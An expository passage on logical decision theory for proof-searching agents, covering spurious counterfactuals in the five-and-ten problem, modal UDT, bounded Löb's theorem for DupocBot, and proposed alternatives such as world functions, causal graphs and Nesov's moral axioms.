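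The rule can also keep a predictor from proving that the agent will take one box, even if the agent is otherwise inclined to do so. Suppose the predictor fills the big box only if it finds a short proof in S that A=1. A few more lines extend such a proof to show that A is not 2. Slepnev's 2012 agent searches through far longer proofs than the predictor does, so it would find this extended proof and, following the rule, return 2. If S is consistent, there is therefore no short proof of A=1, and the predictor leaves the box empty. Slepnev noted that the predictor could search in a stronger theory, such as one with an axiom that the agent's theory is consistent. That theory may have a short proof of A=1 when S has only long ones. But he added that his agent provably fails in this case as well.

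Nesov suggested applying the diagonal rule to the predictor. In his proposal, the predictor tries to prove that the agent will take one box, and predicts that the agent will take both if it finds no proof. Its one-box predictions are therefore always correct. The agent has an extra rule to run S for M steps and take both boxes if it proves in that time that the predictor predicts one-boxing. This would make the prediction wrong, which is impossible, so the agent never finds such a proof within M steps. It decides without knowing the prediction, which may keep it simple enough for the predictor to predict.

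Slepnev asked whether the predictor would then expect the agent to take both boxes. Nesov replied that the agent can fail to prove "the predictor expects one box" and still prove "if I take one box, the predictor expects one box". It needs only the second statement as a reason for taking one box.

Dai objected that the agent would still find the transcript of the faster predictor. Nesov answered that M is very small compared with what the agent could do. The agent finds the conditional and acts on it long before it would reach the transcript. The proposal therefore requires a short proof of the conditional, and Nesov did not show that there is one.

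The same distinction matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent should be unable to prove "I cooperate" before it decides, but it needs to prove "if I cooperate, the other agent cooperates". If nothing about the agents were predictable, even conditionally, both would lose the benefit of cooperating. Nesov suggested that an agent's control over an event might mean that the agent cannot predict the event outright but can predict it on the assumption that it takes a particular action.

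Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are predictors that it should avoid predicting. Nesov acknowledged that he had not proposed a complete decision procedure. He suggested that an agent should perhaps make all sorts of facts unpredictable in this way, as long as it can still predict them given its own action, but he left open whether this is possible. He also left open what happens if an agent makes its opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma unpredictable to itself, and he had no proof that the agent and the weak predictor would settle on one box.

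## Agents that can prove their own action without harm

The diagonal rule protects an agent by preventing S from refuting any of its actions. Some agents are safe without it, even when S proves what they will do. Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, described an agent of this kind that has an oracle for provability in S. It goes by the name of modal UDT, after updateless decision theory and the modal logic that Slepnev used to analyse it. The agent has a finite list of possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst, and a finite list of actions in some fixed order:

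```
def agent():
    for u in outcomes:       # from best to worst
        for a in actions:    # in a fixed order
            if S proves "A=a implies U=u":
                return a
    return default_action
```

In Slepnev's wording of the rule, the agent collects every provable statement of the form "A=a implies U=u", picks the one with the best outcome, and breaks ties by the order of the actions. The two versions always choose the same action, but the loop makes it easier to see when the agent stops.

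### Provability logic

Provability logic is a small language for reasoning about what S proves. Its formulas contain letters that stand for sentences of S, the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and the box. It has no numbers, programs or quantifiers. It adds two principles about the box to the ordinary laws of logic. The first is that if S proves "p implies q" and proves p, then S proves q, and the second is Löb's theorem. It also has a rule for inferring "box p" from a proof of p.

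Solovay showed that these principles are complete for PA, so provability logic proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form. A program can decide whether provability logic proves any given formula, even though no program can decide, for every sentence, whether PA proves it.

A proof-searching agent's action depends on what S proves about that same action, so a formula for the action is circular, with the form "p is equivalent to F(p)". If every p in F(p) is inside a box, the *fixed-point theorem* gives an equivalent formula that doesn't contain p, and all solutions are equivalent to each other. For example, Gödel's sentence is a sentence p that is equivalent to "S does not prove p", and the solution is "S is consistent".

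Slepnev starts with an agent whose only choice is whether to make a sentence p true. It does so if S proves "p implies o", where o is the outcome it wants. Two cases matter here:

- If o is p itself, then S proves "p implies p", so the agent makes p true. S can verify this, so S proves p.
- If o is "not p", then "p implies not p" is just another way to write "not p". So p is true exactly when S proves "not p", and the solution is "S is inconsistent". If S is consistent, p is false, but S cannot prove that it is false.

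A tutorial on Slepnev's idea, *From halting oracles to modal logic*, explains how to translate a whole decision problem into this language. Each question to the oracle becomes a box. The formulas for the agent may mention actions and outcomes only inside boxes, because the agent can't run the world and has to rely on proofs about it. The formulas for the world may mention the action directly, since the world can run the agent. For each action, the fixed-point theorem then gives a formula that no longer refers to the agent. The tutorial concludes, with some caution, that a program could find these formulas and work out which is true, which would make it possible to calculate what the agent would do even though its oracle is impossible.

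### The two bills in both orders

The five-and-ten problem has two possible outcomes, 10 and 5. For each order of the two actions, the definition of modal UDT determines what the agent does and whether S can prove it.

Suppose the agent tries action 2, taking the 10, before action 1. It first checks whether S proves "A=2 implies U=10". S proves this from the code of `world()`, so the agent returns 2. S can verify this short run, because the proof exists and the agent's code returns 2 if it exists. So S proves A=2.

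S therefore also proves that A is not 1, and so proves "A=1 implies U=10" and every other statement of the form "A=1 implies U=u". Nesov's argument for a contradiction began the same way, but no contradiction follows here, because the agent returns 2 after checking one statement and never checks any about action 1. Slepnev's version, which collects all the provable statements before it chooses, would also find "A=1 implies U=10". Action 1 would then only tie with action 2, because the list contains no utility above 10, and the tie goes to action 2.

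Now suppose the agent tries action 1 first.

1. It asks whether S proves "A=1 implies U=10". S proves "A=1 implies U=5" from the code, so this conditional is equivalent to "A is not 1".
2. If S proves that A is not 1, the agent returns 1.
3. If S does not prove it, the agent asks about "A=2 implies U=10". S proves this, so the agent returns 2.
4. So A is not 1 exactly when S does not prove that A is not 1.

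S can prove step 4, which follows from the code of the two programs. "A is not 1" is therefore a Gödel sentence, equivalent to the consistency of S. If S proved it, the agent would return 1 at its first question. S could then also prove that the agent returns 1, so S would be inconsistent. If S is consistent, the agent takes the 10, but S cannot prove this because it cannot prove its own consistency.

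Both agents receive 10, and anyone who trusts S can predict what both will do. The agent that considers action 2 first acts on a "yes", which S can confirm by checking the proof. But the agent that considers action 1 first reaches action 2 only after a "no", and confirming a "no" would require S to show that it does not prove everything.

Whether S can prove A=2 also depends on the list of outcomes. Suppose the designer adds an outcome of 1,000 that `world()` never returns, and keeps action 2 first. If S proved A=2, it would also prove "A=1 implies U=1000". The agent would find that proof when searching for an action that yields 1,000, and would return 1 unless S also refuted A=2. Both cases are impossible if S is sound, so S no longer proves A=2. The agent still takes the 10, but only after S has failed to prove a payoff of 1,000 for either action.

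### Why modal UDT needs no diagonal rule

Suppose S refutes some action a. S then proves "A=a implies U=u" for every outcome u, including the best one on the list. The agent looks for the best outcome before any other, so it stops during that part of its search. It cannot return a, because S would then have proved something false. So it must stop at an action earlier in the order, for which S also proves the best outcome. If S is sound, the agent gets that outcome.

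A sound theory can therefore refute an action only when the agent gets the best outcome on the list anyway. Otherwise S refutes nothing, so it proves at most one payoff for each action. Ranking the outcomes from best to worst has the same effect as the diagonal rule, because a refuted action looks as good as any action can. This fits Benson-Tilsen's result that the agent must treat refuted actions as the best ones.

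Slepnev first claimed that the design makes all spurious moral arguments unprovable. A reader pointed out an exception, which works like the two-bills example with action 2 first. S proves that the agent takes the better action, and so proves a spurious payoff for the other one. In the current version of the post, Slepnev claims only that spurious moral arguments never lead the agent to a worse outcome.

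The ranking also blocks the argument that misleads the agent in *Embedded Agency*. That agent takes the 5 because of a proof that taking the 10 pays 0. Modal UDT considers payoffs below 10 only if S proves no payoff of 10 for any action. S proves "A=2 implies U=10" whatever else it proves, so modal UDT never considers the lower payoffs.

### The outcome the agent gets, and outcomes it misses

Like Slepnev's 2010 agent, modal UDT acts on a proved conditional of the form "if I take this action, I get this outcome", and taking the action makes the "if" part true. If S is sound, the agent therefore gets that outcome, even if S also proves spurious payoffs for the actions it did not take.

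Suppose that S proves some payoff for every action, as it does in simple worlds, and let the best of these be 10. The agent stops at 10 at the latest. If it stops earlier, it has found a proof of a higher payoff for the action it takes, and it receives that payoff. So it gets at least 10.

This guarantee covers only what S proves. In the earlier world, action 1 yields 10 if S is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 yields 5. If the agent tries action 1 before action 2, a consistent S cannot prove "A=1 implies U=10". If it did, the agent would return 1 and S would prove its own consistency, as with Slepnev's 2010 agent. S also does not prove that the agent won't take action 1, because "A=1 implies U=10" would follow. The agent therefore returns 2 and gets 5, although "A=1 implies U=10" is true and the world's code gives action 1 the higher utility.

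Reversing the order of the actions changes the result. The agent now first checks whether S proves "A=2 implies U=10". If the agent returns 1, then S does not prove this statement, so S is consistent and action 1 yields 10. This argument can be formalized in S, so S proves "A=1 implies U=10". If S is sound, it does not prove the first statement, because it would then also prove that the agent does not take action 2, and the agent would take it. The agent therefore goes on to action 1 and gets 10. Because the proofs in S are about the agent's own code, a change to the code that looks irrelevant can make a better outcome provable.

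### A program that waits for proof of its own cooperation

Modal UDT needs an oracle, but an ordinary program can also prove its own action and act on the proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". DupocBot(k), as later work calls it, is a FairBot with a limit of k symbols on the proofs it considers:

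```
def DupocBot(k, opponent):
    if S has a proof, at most k symbols long,
            that opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k):
        return cooperate
    else:
        return defect
```

If S is sound, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Against an exact copy of itself, it cooperates only if it first proves that it will cooperate.

Both copies cooperate if k is large enough. The proof each copy searches for might seem impossible to fit in k symbols, because it would have to show that the program finds a proof that it finds a proof, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% expected the search to fail, in which case both copies would defect.

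The ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not establish this, because a proof longer than k symbols has no effect on the programs. Write "box-k P" for the statement that S has a proof of P with at most k symbols. Critch's bounded theorem concerns a statement P(k) about a number k. In the form that DupocBot needs, it says that if S proves

> for every k above some threshold, box-k P(k) implies P(k),

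then there is a possibly higher threshold above which S has a proof of P(k) with at most k symbols. If P(k) is the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy, the condition follows from the program's code.

### How the proof fits within the limit

The proof of the bounded theorem follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem but keeps track of proof length. Critch and colleagues outline it for DupocBot. Let g be a number smaller than k, to be chosen later.

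1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if S has a proof of Ψ with at most g symbols, both programs cooperate". Gödel's diagonal lemma provides such sentences. Critch extended the lemma to sentences with a variable, so that a single proof covers every k.
2. Suppose S has a proof of Ψ with at most g symbols. S can check that proof, and so prove that it exists. Together with Ψ itself, this yields a proof that both programs cooperate. If g is small enough compared with k, the whole proof has at most k symbols.
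3. Both programs then find this proof and cooperate. So if S has a proof of Ψ with at most g symbols, both programs cooperate. This is what Ψ states, so steps 2 and 3 amount to a proof of Ψ.
4. If this proof of Ψ has at most g symbols, then by step 2 there is a proof of cooperation with at most k symbols. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The sentence Ψ refers to itself, so the proof doesn't have to go through an endless series of programs that reason about each other. Only steps 3 and 4 use the programs' rule, which is to cooperate once they have the proof.

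The number g has to be large enough for the proof of Ψ and small enough for step 2. Suppose the proof of Ψ has 5,000 symbols and checking a proof takes ten times as many symbols as the proof itself. Step 2 then needs about 55,000 symbols plus a few more lines. DupocBot(100,000) has enough room for this. DupocBot(20,000) does not, so two copies of it defect unless a shorter proof exists.

The proof of Ψ always fits when k is large because its length grows very slowly with k. The steps are the same for every k, and the proof gets longer only because it contains the number k written out. In binary, a million takes 20 digits and a billion takes 30. The theorem therefore requires a notation in which the length of a number grows like its logarithm. The traditional notation of PA, which writes 5 as SSSSS0, would need more than k symbols to write k.

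Critch and colleagues list four conditions on the proof system:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write a number k with a number of symbols proportional to the logarithm of k.
- It allows abbreviations within proofs.
- It can check a proof with another proof that is at most some fixed number of times as long.

The general theorem also lets the programs rely on proofs shorter than k. This is useful for a variant called CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Deriving this conditional from a proof that both copies of CIMCIC cooperate takes a few more lines. Critch and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to proofs of at most k/2 symbols, which leaves the other k/2 symbols for those lines. Two copies of CIMCIC also cooperate for large k.

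The order in which DupocBot searches doesn't affect the result, because it looks for a proof of one statement and no other proof can end its search. Critch and colleagues note that if the search began with the right proof, both programs would cooperate almost at once. The agents that stop at the first adequate moral argument, by contrast, may choose differently when the order changes.

### The 2026 formalization

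*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves the result about DupocBot again, this time for a specific proof system. The earlier work assumed that the proof system met the four conditions but didn't specify the system. The 2026 paper uses PA with two extra symbols for "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

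Duclaux and colleagues do not have to assume any of the conditions for this system. It can express computable functions because it contains PA, its numbers are binary, and the proof doesn't use abbreviations. The last condition, which limits the number of symbols needed to check a proof, is the hardest to justify. They prove that this number is bounded by a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length, rather than assuming the stronger bound of a fixed multiple of the length. Ignoring constant factors, the polynomial bound allows up to 10⁴⁸ symbols for checking a proof of 1,000 symbols. It is still enough because the proofs that have to be checked grow only like a power of the logarithm of k, and for large k the sixteenth power of such a number is far below k. But the theorem does not establish how large k has to be, and a bound this loose gives no reason to expect cooperation at limits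 that a real computer could search.

Duclaux and colleagues also wrote the whole argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with language models producing most of the code. The code is about 159,000 lines long, and 96,000 of those lines prove the bound on checking proofs. Lean's kernel checks every theorem, so readers don't have to trust the language models, but they still have to trust that the definitions describe the intended programs.

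The new system also settles a match that Critch and colleagues had left open, between DupocBot(k) and its reverse, CupodBot(k), which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. They conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping the two actions turns each program into the other, so the programs act in opposite ways if the proof system also treats the two actions alike, which had not been guaranteed. Duclaux and colleagues designed their system so that swapping the actions throughout a proof always gives another proof of the same length. The programs therefore act in opposite ways in this system. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects, and the conjecture is true for this system for every k.

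In that match, CupodBot cooperates because its search fails, and DupocBot doesn't find a proof of this. Modal UDT had a similar limitation when its action depended on a "no" from the oracle. When the search is limited, S can always prove that a failed search fails, since there are finitely many proofs to check, but that proof may be too long for the agent to find. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with AntiBot(k), which cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that it defects, and otherwise defects. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it defects, and S proves this, but only with proofs of more than k symbols. AntiBot in effect applies the diagonal rule to one of its actions, with a fixed limit on proof length.

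No one knows in general how much longer than k such proofs must be. The question is related to the length of the shortest proof that S yields no contradiction within n symbols, and whether a proof of about n symbols exists is an open problem. Nine of the 78 pairings among the study's twelve programs depend on this problem. DupocBot's match against its copy does not, because both programs act on a search that succeeds.

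### Acting on the proof

An agent runs into Nesov's contradiction when it proves that it will take one action and then finds a reason to take another. Slepnev's 2010 agent is at risk because it uses a proof of A=2 as another premise when comparing payoffs. DupocBot doesn't compare payoffs and cooperates once it has the proof, so its action agrees with what it has proved. Modal UDT does compare actions, but when S proves its action, that action already has the best outcome on the list, and no further conditional can change the choice.

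Acting on the proof keeps the theory consistent, but it doesn't make the action a good one. For example, CupodBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. When two copies play each other, a proof of defection would make both defect, just as a proof of cooperation makes two copies of DupocBot cooperate. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists for large k, so both copies of CupodBot defect. CupodBot therefore does worse against its own copy than DupocBot does, even though it seems more generous.

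A program called DIMCID fails in a way closer to the five-and-ten problem. It defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that for large k it defects against every opponent, although Critch and colleagues had thought it obvious that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. A proof that DIMCID defects refutes the "if" part of its conditional, so a few more lines prove the whole conditional, and DIMCID then defects. The bounded theorem then gives a proof that DIMCID defects, whatever the opponent does.

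Because of this, DIMCID misses the benefit of cooperating with DupocBot. DIMCID defects, so DupocBot can't prove that DIMCID cooperates, and it defects too. CIMCIC also acts on a conditional about its own cooperation, but it and DupocBot both cooperate for large k. When CIMCIC acts on its conditional, it cooperates, which makes the "if" part true. If S is sound, its opponent must then cooperate too. When modal UDT acts on a conditional, it also makes the "if" part true. DIMCID makes its "if" part false by defecting, so its conditional can be true even when the opponent would have cooperated.

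## Replacing the conditional "if I take this action"

An agent like Slepnev's cannot safely learn its action early, because a proof of A=2 also proves every conditional that begins with "A=1". Several proposals therefore replace these conditionals. The agent may learn A, but it compares its options using statements that a proof about A should not make trivially provable.

### The world as a function

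In the comments on Nesov's post of October 2010, a reader suggested that the agent describe the world as a function W(x), where x stands for any possible agent. The agent would prove which x does best and then do what that x does. In 2012 another reader put nearly the same idea to Slepnev, with x as an action. For the five-and-ten problem the function is short:

```
def W(x):
    if x == 1:
        return 5
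    if x == 2:
        return 10
```

The agent proves "W(1)=5" and "W(2)=10", and returns 2. Neither equation mentions A or has an "if" part. An agent that has proved A=2 can still derive "A=1 implies U=1000000", but it doesn't use such statements, and "W(1)=1000000" does not follow from them because W(1) is the output of a program that never calls `agent()`.

Another advantage, according to the first reader, was that the theory itself could contain the principle that the agent maximizes utility. An earlier axiom of this kind, which compared the payoffs implied by "A=1" and "A=2", made the theory inconsistent. Restated for W, the axiom is that no action has a higher value of W than A. S then proves A=2 without contradiction, because W(1) is still 5.

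The difficulty is finding W. Slepnev replied that `world()` takes no input, and that the physics of our world looks more like a program without inputs, containing many logical correlates of the agent, than like a function that takes the agent as an argument. Demski and Garrabrant also list the fact that the environment is not a function among the obstacles for embedded agents. Slepnev's reader did not think this was an obstacle, since one can always rewrite a world that contains the agent as a function of the agent. Slepnev agreed, but pointed out that there are many ways to do so.

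Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against `agent2()`, a slightly altered copy of itself that always returns the same action. The world program calls both and returns the first player's payoff. This is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if only the first player defects, and 0 if only the second does. Here are three ways to turn the program into a function of x:

| Calls that x replaces | W(cooperate) | W(defect) |
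|---|---|---|
| neither | U | U |
| `agent()` only | 2 or 0 | 3 or 1 |
| `agent()` and `agent2()` | 2 | 1 |

All three functions return U when x is the agent's actual action, so that test cannot distinguish them. The first gives the agent no reason to prefer either action. Under the second, defecting gives the agent 1 more whatever the copy does, so the agent defects, the copy does the same, and the agent gets 1. Under the third, the agent cooperates and gets 2. The proposal assumes what the proof search was meant to discover. Slepnev concluded that finding the "one true rewrite" would take the kind of mathematics he and the others were trying to develop.

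An overlooked copy also makes it dangerous again for the agent to know its action. Suppose an agent that uses the second function proved early that it cooperates. It could then prove that `agent2()` cooperates too, so W(defect) is 3 and W(cooperate) is 2. It would defect, and S would be inconsistent.

Letting x range over agents instead of actions, as the first reader wanted, makes the problem worse. Slepnev warned that a function of the agent's source code could behave arbitrarily for other programs and still match `world()` for the real one. For example, W could pay 1,000,000 to every program whose code differs from that of `agent()` by even a space, and otherwise run `world()`. Any program except the actual one would then be the best possible agent, and the actual one would gain nothing by copying such a program's action.

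Nesov called the underlying mistake *explicit dependence bias*, the temptation to trust a dependence just because the problem statement shows it, as with the function `world3(action)`, which didn't account for the predictor. His remedy, the reverse of the reader's proposal, is to plug `agent()` into the function and let the agent find every dependence itself.

In a later discussion, a forum user tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the world program refer to the agent's choices only through its argument. The user was asked in reply how anyone could check this. Someone might copy the agent's code, rename its symbols, run it inside several layers of emulators, and put the result in a program that also contains a planet and a few billion people. Nesov added that believing a correct function exists doesn't help much if one cannot find it.

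### Setting the action in a graph

Causal decision theory (CDT), the standard theory in academic philosophy, in effect uses the second function in the table. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein describe CDT using the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each node is a variable and arrows run from causes to effects. CDT evaluates an action by cutting the arrows that lead into the node for the agent's action, setting that node to the chosen value, and working out the effects along the remaining arrows. Pearl calls this an *intervention*.

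In the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents, one node represents the agent's action and another the opponent's. Both have arrows to the agent's utility, but there is no arrow between them. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating has expected utility 2p and defecting has expected utility 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. CDT therefore recommends defecting, even against an identical agent.

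Soares and Fallenstein's first attempt at a better method adds a node for the agent's algorithm, with arrows to both players' actions, and intervenes on that node instead. If the algorithm outputs "cooperate", both players cooperate and the agent gets 2, and if it outputs "defect", the agent gets 1. This matches the third function in the table.

An intervention first removes the link between the agent's action and whatever determined it, and then sets A=1. A proof of A=2 starts from the code of `agent()`, which no longer determines the action in the altered graph, so the false "if" part causes no contradiction. An agent could therefore know its own action and still evaluate the others.

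However, someone has to draw the graph and mark the agent's place in it. This is hard even for CDT, because an accurate description of a machine contains transistors but no node labelled "action". Treating the action as a single node also discards information that may matter. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that might overheat if it chooses an action that takes more computation.

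The node for an algorithm is harder still, since the graph has to separate algorithms from the physical processes that carry them out. The opponent may run the same algorithm in another programming language or in a disguised form. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a 2012 forum post, proposes a partial solution. (ADT, ambient decision theory, is Nesov's name for his approach.) It gives the agent a module called the Correlator, which searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that two programs have the same output. The module could identify `agent2()` as a copy, but it could not match the two agents that use oracles to check for refuted actions in different orders, because a consistent S doesn't prove that they act alike.

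Even a perfect detector of copies would not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. An agent that recognized only exact copies would treat this opponent as independent, and so would defect. The right graph has arrows to the opponent's action from both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness.

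The second obstacle Soares and Fallenstein raise is that it is unclear how to define the "logical updates" that should follow the intervention. Changing the agent's output clearly affects a program defined as copying it. It is much less clear how the change should affect a program that never refers to the agent but tends to agree with it, or another agent that acts on a rough model of this one.

They also observe that a good account of these updates would make the graph unnecessary, because the environment is itself an algorithm and one could trace the effects of "A=a" directly through its code. A proof-searching agent does this. It finds the relevant copies of itself while proving that its action leads to a certain payoff, so nobody has to show it where it is in the world.

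But false "if" parts become a problem again with proofs, and Soares and Fallenstein give a very simple example. A program always returns Low, which pays 1. Med would have paid 2 and High would have paid 3. Suppose modal UDT's rule is applied from outside to find the best action for this program. The rule looks first for an action that provably pays 3. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves "A=Med implies U=3", and if the rule tries Med before High, it recommends Med. Modal UDT avoids this error when it applies the rule to itself, because it would act on such a proof and so make S unsound, whereas the constant program returns Low whatever is proved.

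In a graph, by contrast, setting the program's output to High gives 3. The answer is correct, but Soares and Fallenstein doubt that the question always makes sense. They ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent, and what would happen if it "chose" High.

Philosophers call a conditional with a logically impossible "if" part a *counterpossible*. Some counterpossibles seem reasonable. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. If P were equal to NP, much of the cryptography on the Internet could fail. Soares and Fallenstein note that this conditional would still seem correct after someone had proved that P ≠ NP. In classical logic, however, it would then be no better than the claim that if P were equal to NP, everyone would be rich.

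### What a proof would bring about

In May 2012 Nesov proposed a conditional that keeps the proof search but does not need the agent's place in the world. Slepnev had just shown that a malicious proof searcher could make an agent take any action. Nesov concluded that if the inference system can overrule the agent's preferences, it might as well make the decision and leave the agent only to carry it out. He called a theory that makes the decision this way a *consequentialist formal system*.

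A theory decides nothing except which theorems it has. Nesov's idea was to choose theorems by their consequences. The theory considers what would follow if it proved some statement P, and it accepts P if the result is the best possible. He expressed this with an axiom for every statement P and every payoff u:

> If (box P implies U=u) and U is at most u, then P.

Nesov calls these *moral axioms*. The agent needs one more ingredient, a new symbol B that stands for a statement and has no definition. B has no meaning apart from the agent's response to it:

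```
def agent():
    if S proves B:
        return 1
    if S proves "not B":
        return 2
```

In Nesov's example, action 1 pays 10 and action 2 pays 5, the reverse of the usual five-and-ten problem. The theory proceeds as follows:

1. From the code of `agent()`, S proves "box B implies A=1".
2. From the code of `world()`, S proves "A=1 implies U=10". Hence box B implies U=10.
3. S also proves that U is at most 10.
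4. The moral axiom for B, with u=10, now yields B.
5. The agent learns that S proves B, returns 1 and receives 10.

The corresponding argument for "not B" fails because a proof of "not B" would lead to action 2 and a payoff of 5, and S cannot prove that U is at most 5.

The order of the two questions in the program affects whether S can prove its own consistency. Nesov stated two rules, that a proof of B leads to action 1 and a proof of "not B" leads to action 2. If S contained both rules without qualification, it could prove that B and "not B" do not both have proofs, since A has only one value, and S would thereby prove its own consistency. An agent that asks about B first avoids this, because S then proves only that a proof of "not B" leads to action 2 when B has no proof.

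Löb's theorem does not apply to Nesov's agent, although one reader expected it to undermine the proposal. The agent performs an action when it proves a certain statement, so the reader thought S would prove "box P implies P" for every statement "A=a", and therefore prove every one of them. This would happen if the agent returned 1 on finding a proof of "A=1". Nesov's agent instead returns 1 on finding a proof of B, so S proves "box B implies A=1", which is not of the form "box P implies P".

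Once S has proved B, it can check the proof, so it also proves "box B" and therefore A=1. Earlier agents could not safely use such knowledge, but this one can because, as Nesov notes at the end of his post, it evaluates an action by what would follow from a *proof* that it takes that action. When S proves A=1, it refutes "A=2", but it does not refute "S proves that A=2". To do that, S would have to prove that some statement has no proof in S, and so prove its own consistency, which a consistent S cannot do. S can therefore never refute the "if" part of the new conditional.

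The reader who had worried about Löb's theorem was persuaded, and thought the design should do well in Agent Simulates Predictor. The weak predictor in that problem needs a short proof of what the agent will do, and this agent has no reason to prevent one.

### The axiom for an absurd statement

The moral axioms apply to every statement, and another reader tried them on 0=1. In Nesov's example U is at most 10, so the axiom for P and u=10 reduces to "if (box P implies U=10), then P". Let P be 0=1, and suppose S does not prove it. Then box P is false, so "box P implies U=10" is vacuously true, and the axiom yields 0=1. Since 0=1 is false, the supposition must be wrong. This argument can be carried out within S, so S proves that S proves 0=1.

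This is already alarming, but a consistent theory can assert its own inconsistency. The reader went on to show that in this case the contradiction is real:

1. S proves "box P", where P is still 0=1.
2. The axiom for u=10 says that if the conditional "box P implies U=10" holds, then 0=1. So the conditional is false, and U is not 10.
3. Because S proves "box P", the conditional "box P implies U=5" is equivalent to U=5. The axiom for u=5 therefore says that if U is 5, then 0=1. So U is not 5.
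4. The code of `world()` shows that U is 5 or 10. S has proved a contradiction, and so it proves everything.

The reader's own version derived every statement directly. If S is inconsistent, it proves any P, so every moral axiom reduces to "if U=u, then P". Once S can show that U has one of finitely many values, P follows.

Vacuous truth is again responsible, but in a different way. The point of the new conditional was that S cannot refute "S proves 0=1". But the moral axiom also covers the case in which no proof of 0=1 exists, and there the conditional is vacuously true. The axiom amounts to the claim that every statement is either provable or true.

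Nesov accepted the objection and added it to his post, saying he was not sure what could be salvaged. He noted that any statement S can easily refute would cause the same problem, not just 0=1.

### Three suggested repairs

The commenters proposed replacing the moral axioms with a rule of inference. If S has proved "box P implies U=u" and "U is at most u", it may infer P. The rule doesn't allow the reverse inference, from the falsity of P to the falsity of the conditional, which is the step that began the contradiction. Nesov said he had intended a one-way inference all along, though he would have liked to keep the standard rules. The commenter who suggested the rule was "not confident at all" that it would work.

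It fails on another problem, which Nesov had listed himself. Once S has proved B, it proves U=10. It can then prove "box P implies U=10" for every P, because the "then" part is already a theorem, and the rule lets S prove every P, including 0=1. S therefore also proves "not B", and the agent is protected only because it checks for B first. Any argument that relies on the consistency of S fails. Nesov thought this might be tolerable, since what the theory does after securing the best payoff no longer matters, but S is inconsistent whatever order its proofs are found in.

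Nesov illustrated this problem with Dai's coordination game, in which two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, must choose different options. Nesov gave each copy its own symbol, T1 or T2. The copies get the best payoff if S proves "T1 and not T2" or if it proves "T2 and not T1". Since either theorem would lead to the best payoff, S may prove both, and they contradict each other. If S cannot predict what its agents will do after it proves a contradiction, it cannot show that either theorem leads to the best payoff, so it might not prove either.

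A second repair would restrict the axioms to symbols without content, such as B. This rules out 0=1, but the restriction must also exclude "not B", because otherwise the axiom for "not B" would apply as soon as S had proved U=10. The axioms for bare symbols cannot produce a contradiction, because each has the form "if ..., then B" and they all hold if B is read as true.

A consistent theory can still lead an agent to choose a bad action. An example is the usual five-and-ten problem, where action 1 yields 5, with an agent that returns 1 if S proves B and 2 otherwise.

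- Suppose S does not prove B. Then "box B implies U=10" is vacuously true, and U is at most 10, so the axiom for u=10 yields B.
- Suppose S does prove B. The agent returns 1 and U is 5. Then "box B implies U=5" is true, and U is at most 5, so the axiom for u=5 yields B.

B follows in both cases. This reasoning can be carried out in S, so S proves B, and the agent takes the 5. If the designer keeps only the axiom for the highest payoff, the second case no longer yields B, and the agent takes the 10. But the theory then helps only when S can prove that some action achieves the highest possible payoff. Nesov counted this among the faults of his original axioms too, since they allowed only "knowably perfect" decisions. If S could prove only that U is at most 1,000, the argument for B in his example would not get past step 3.

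The last suggestion was relevance logic, in which a conditional holds only if its "if" part has some bearing on its "then" part. The commenter hoped that this would make the implication work in one direction only, but standard relevance logics still allow one to go from "P implies Q" to "not Q implies not P". However, a false "if" part does not make a conditional true in such a logic, so S could not infer "box P" from the failure of "box P implies U=10". A true "then" part does not make a conditional true either, so a proof of U=10 would not trigger all the other axioms. Of the three repairs, this is the only one that deals with both faults. It would also take the most work, because the results on which these agents depend, from the representation of programs to Löb's theorem, are theorems about classical theories. Someone would have to prove them again or find substitutes, which nobody in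 the discussion attempted.

### Weakening the logic of belief

Löb's theorem is behind many of the spurious moral arguments that mislead agents, which suggests changing the principles that lead to it. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, does this for the logics that philosophers and game theorists use to describe knowledge and belief. In these logics the box means "the agent believes" or "the agent knows". Löb's theorem then holds for an agent that meets four conditions:

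- It can form sentences about its own beliefs, such as "I do not believe this sentence".
- If it believes "P implies Q" and believes P, it believes Q.
- It believes every theorem of the logic.
- If it believes P, it believes that it believes P. Philosophers call this *positive introspection*.

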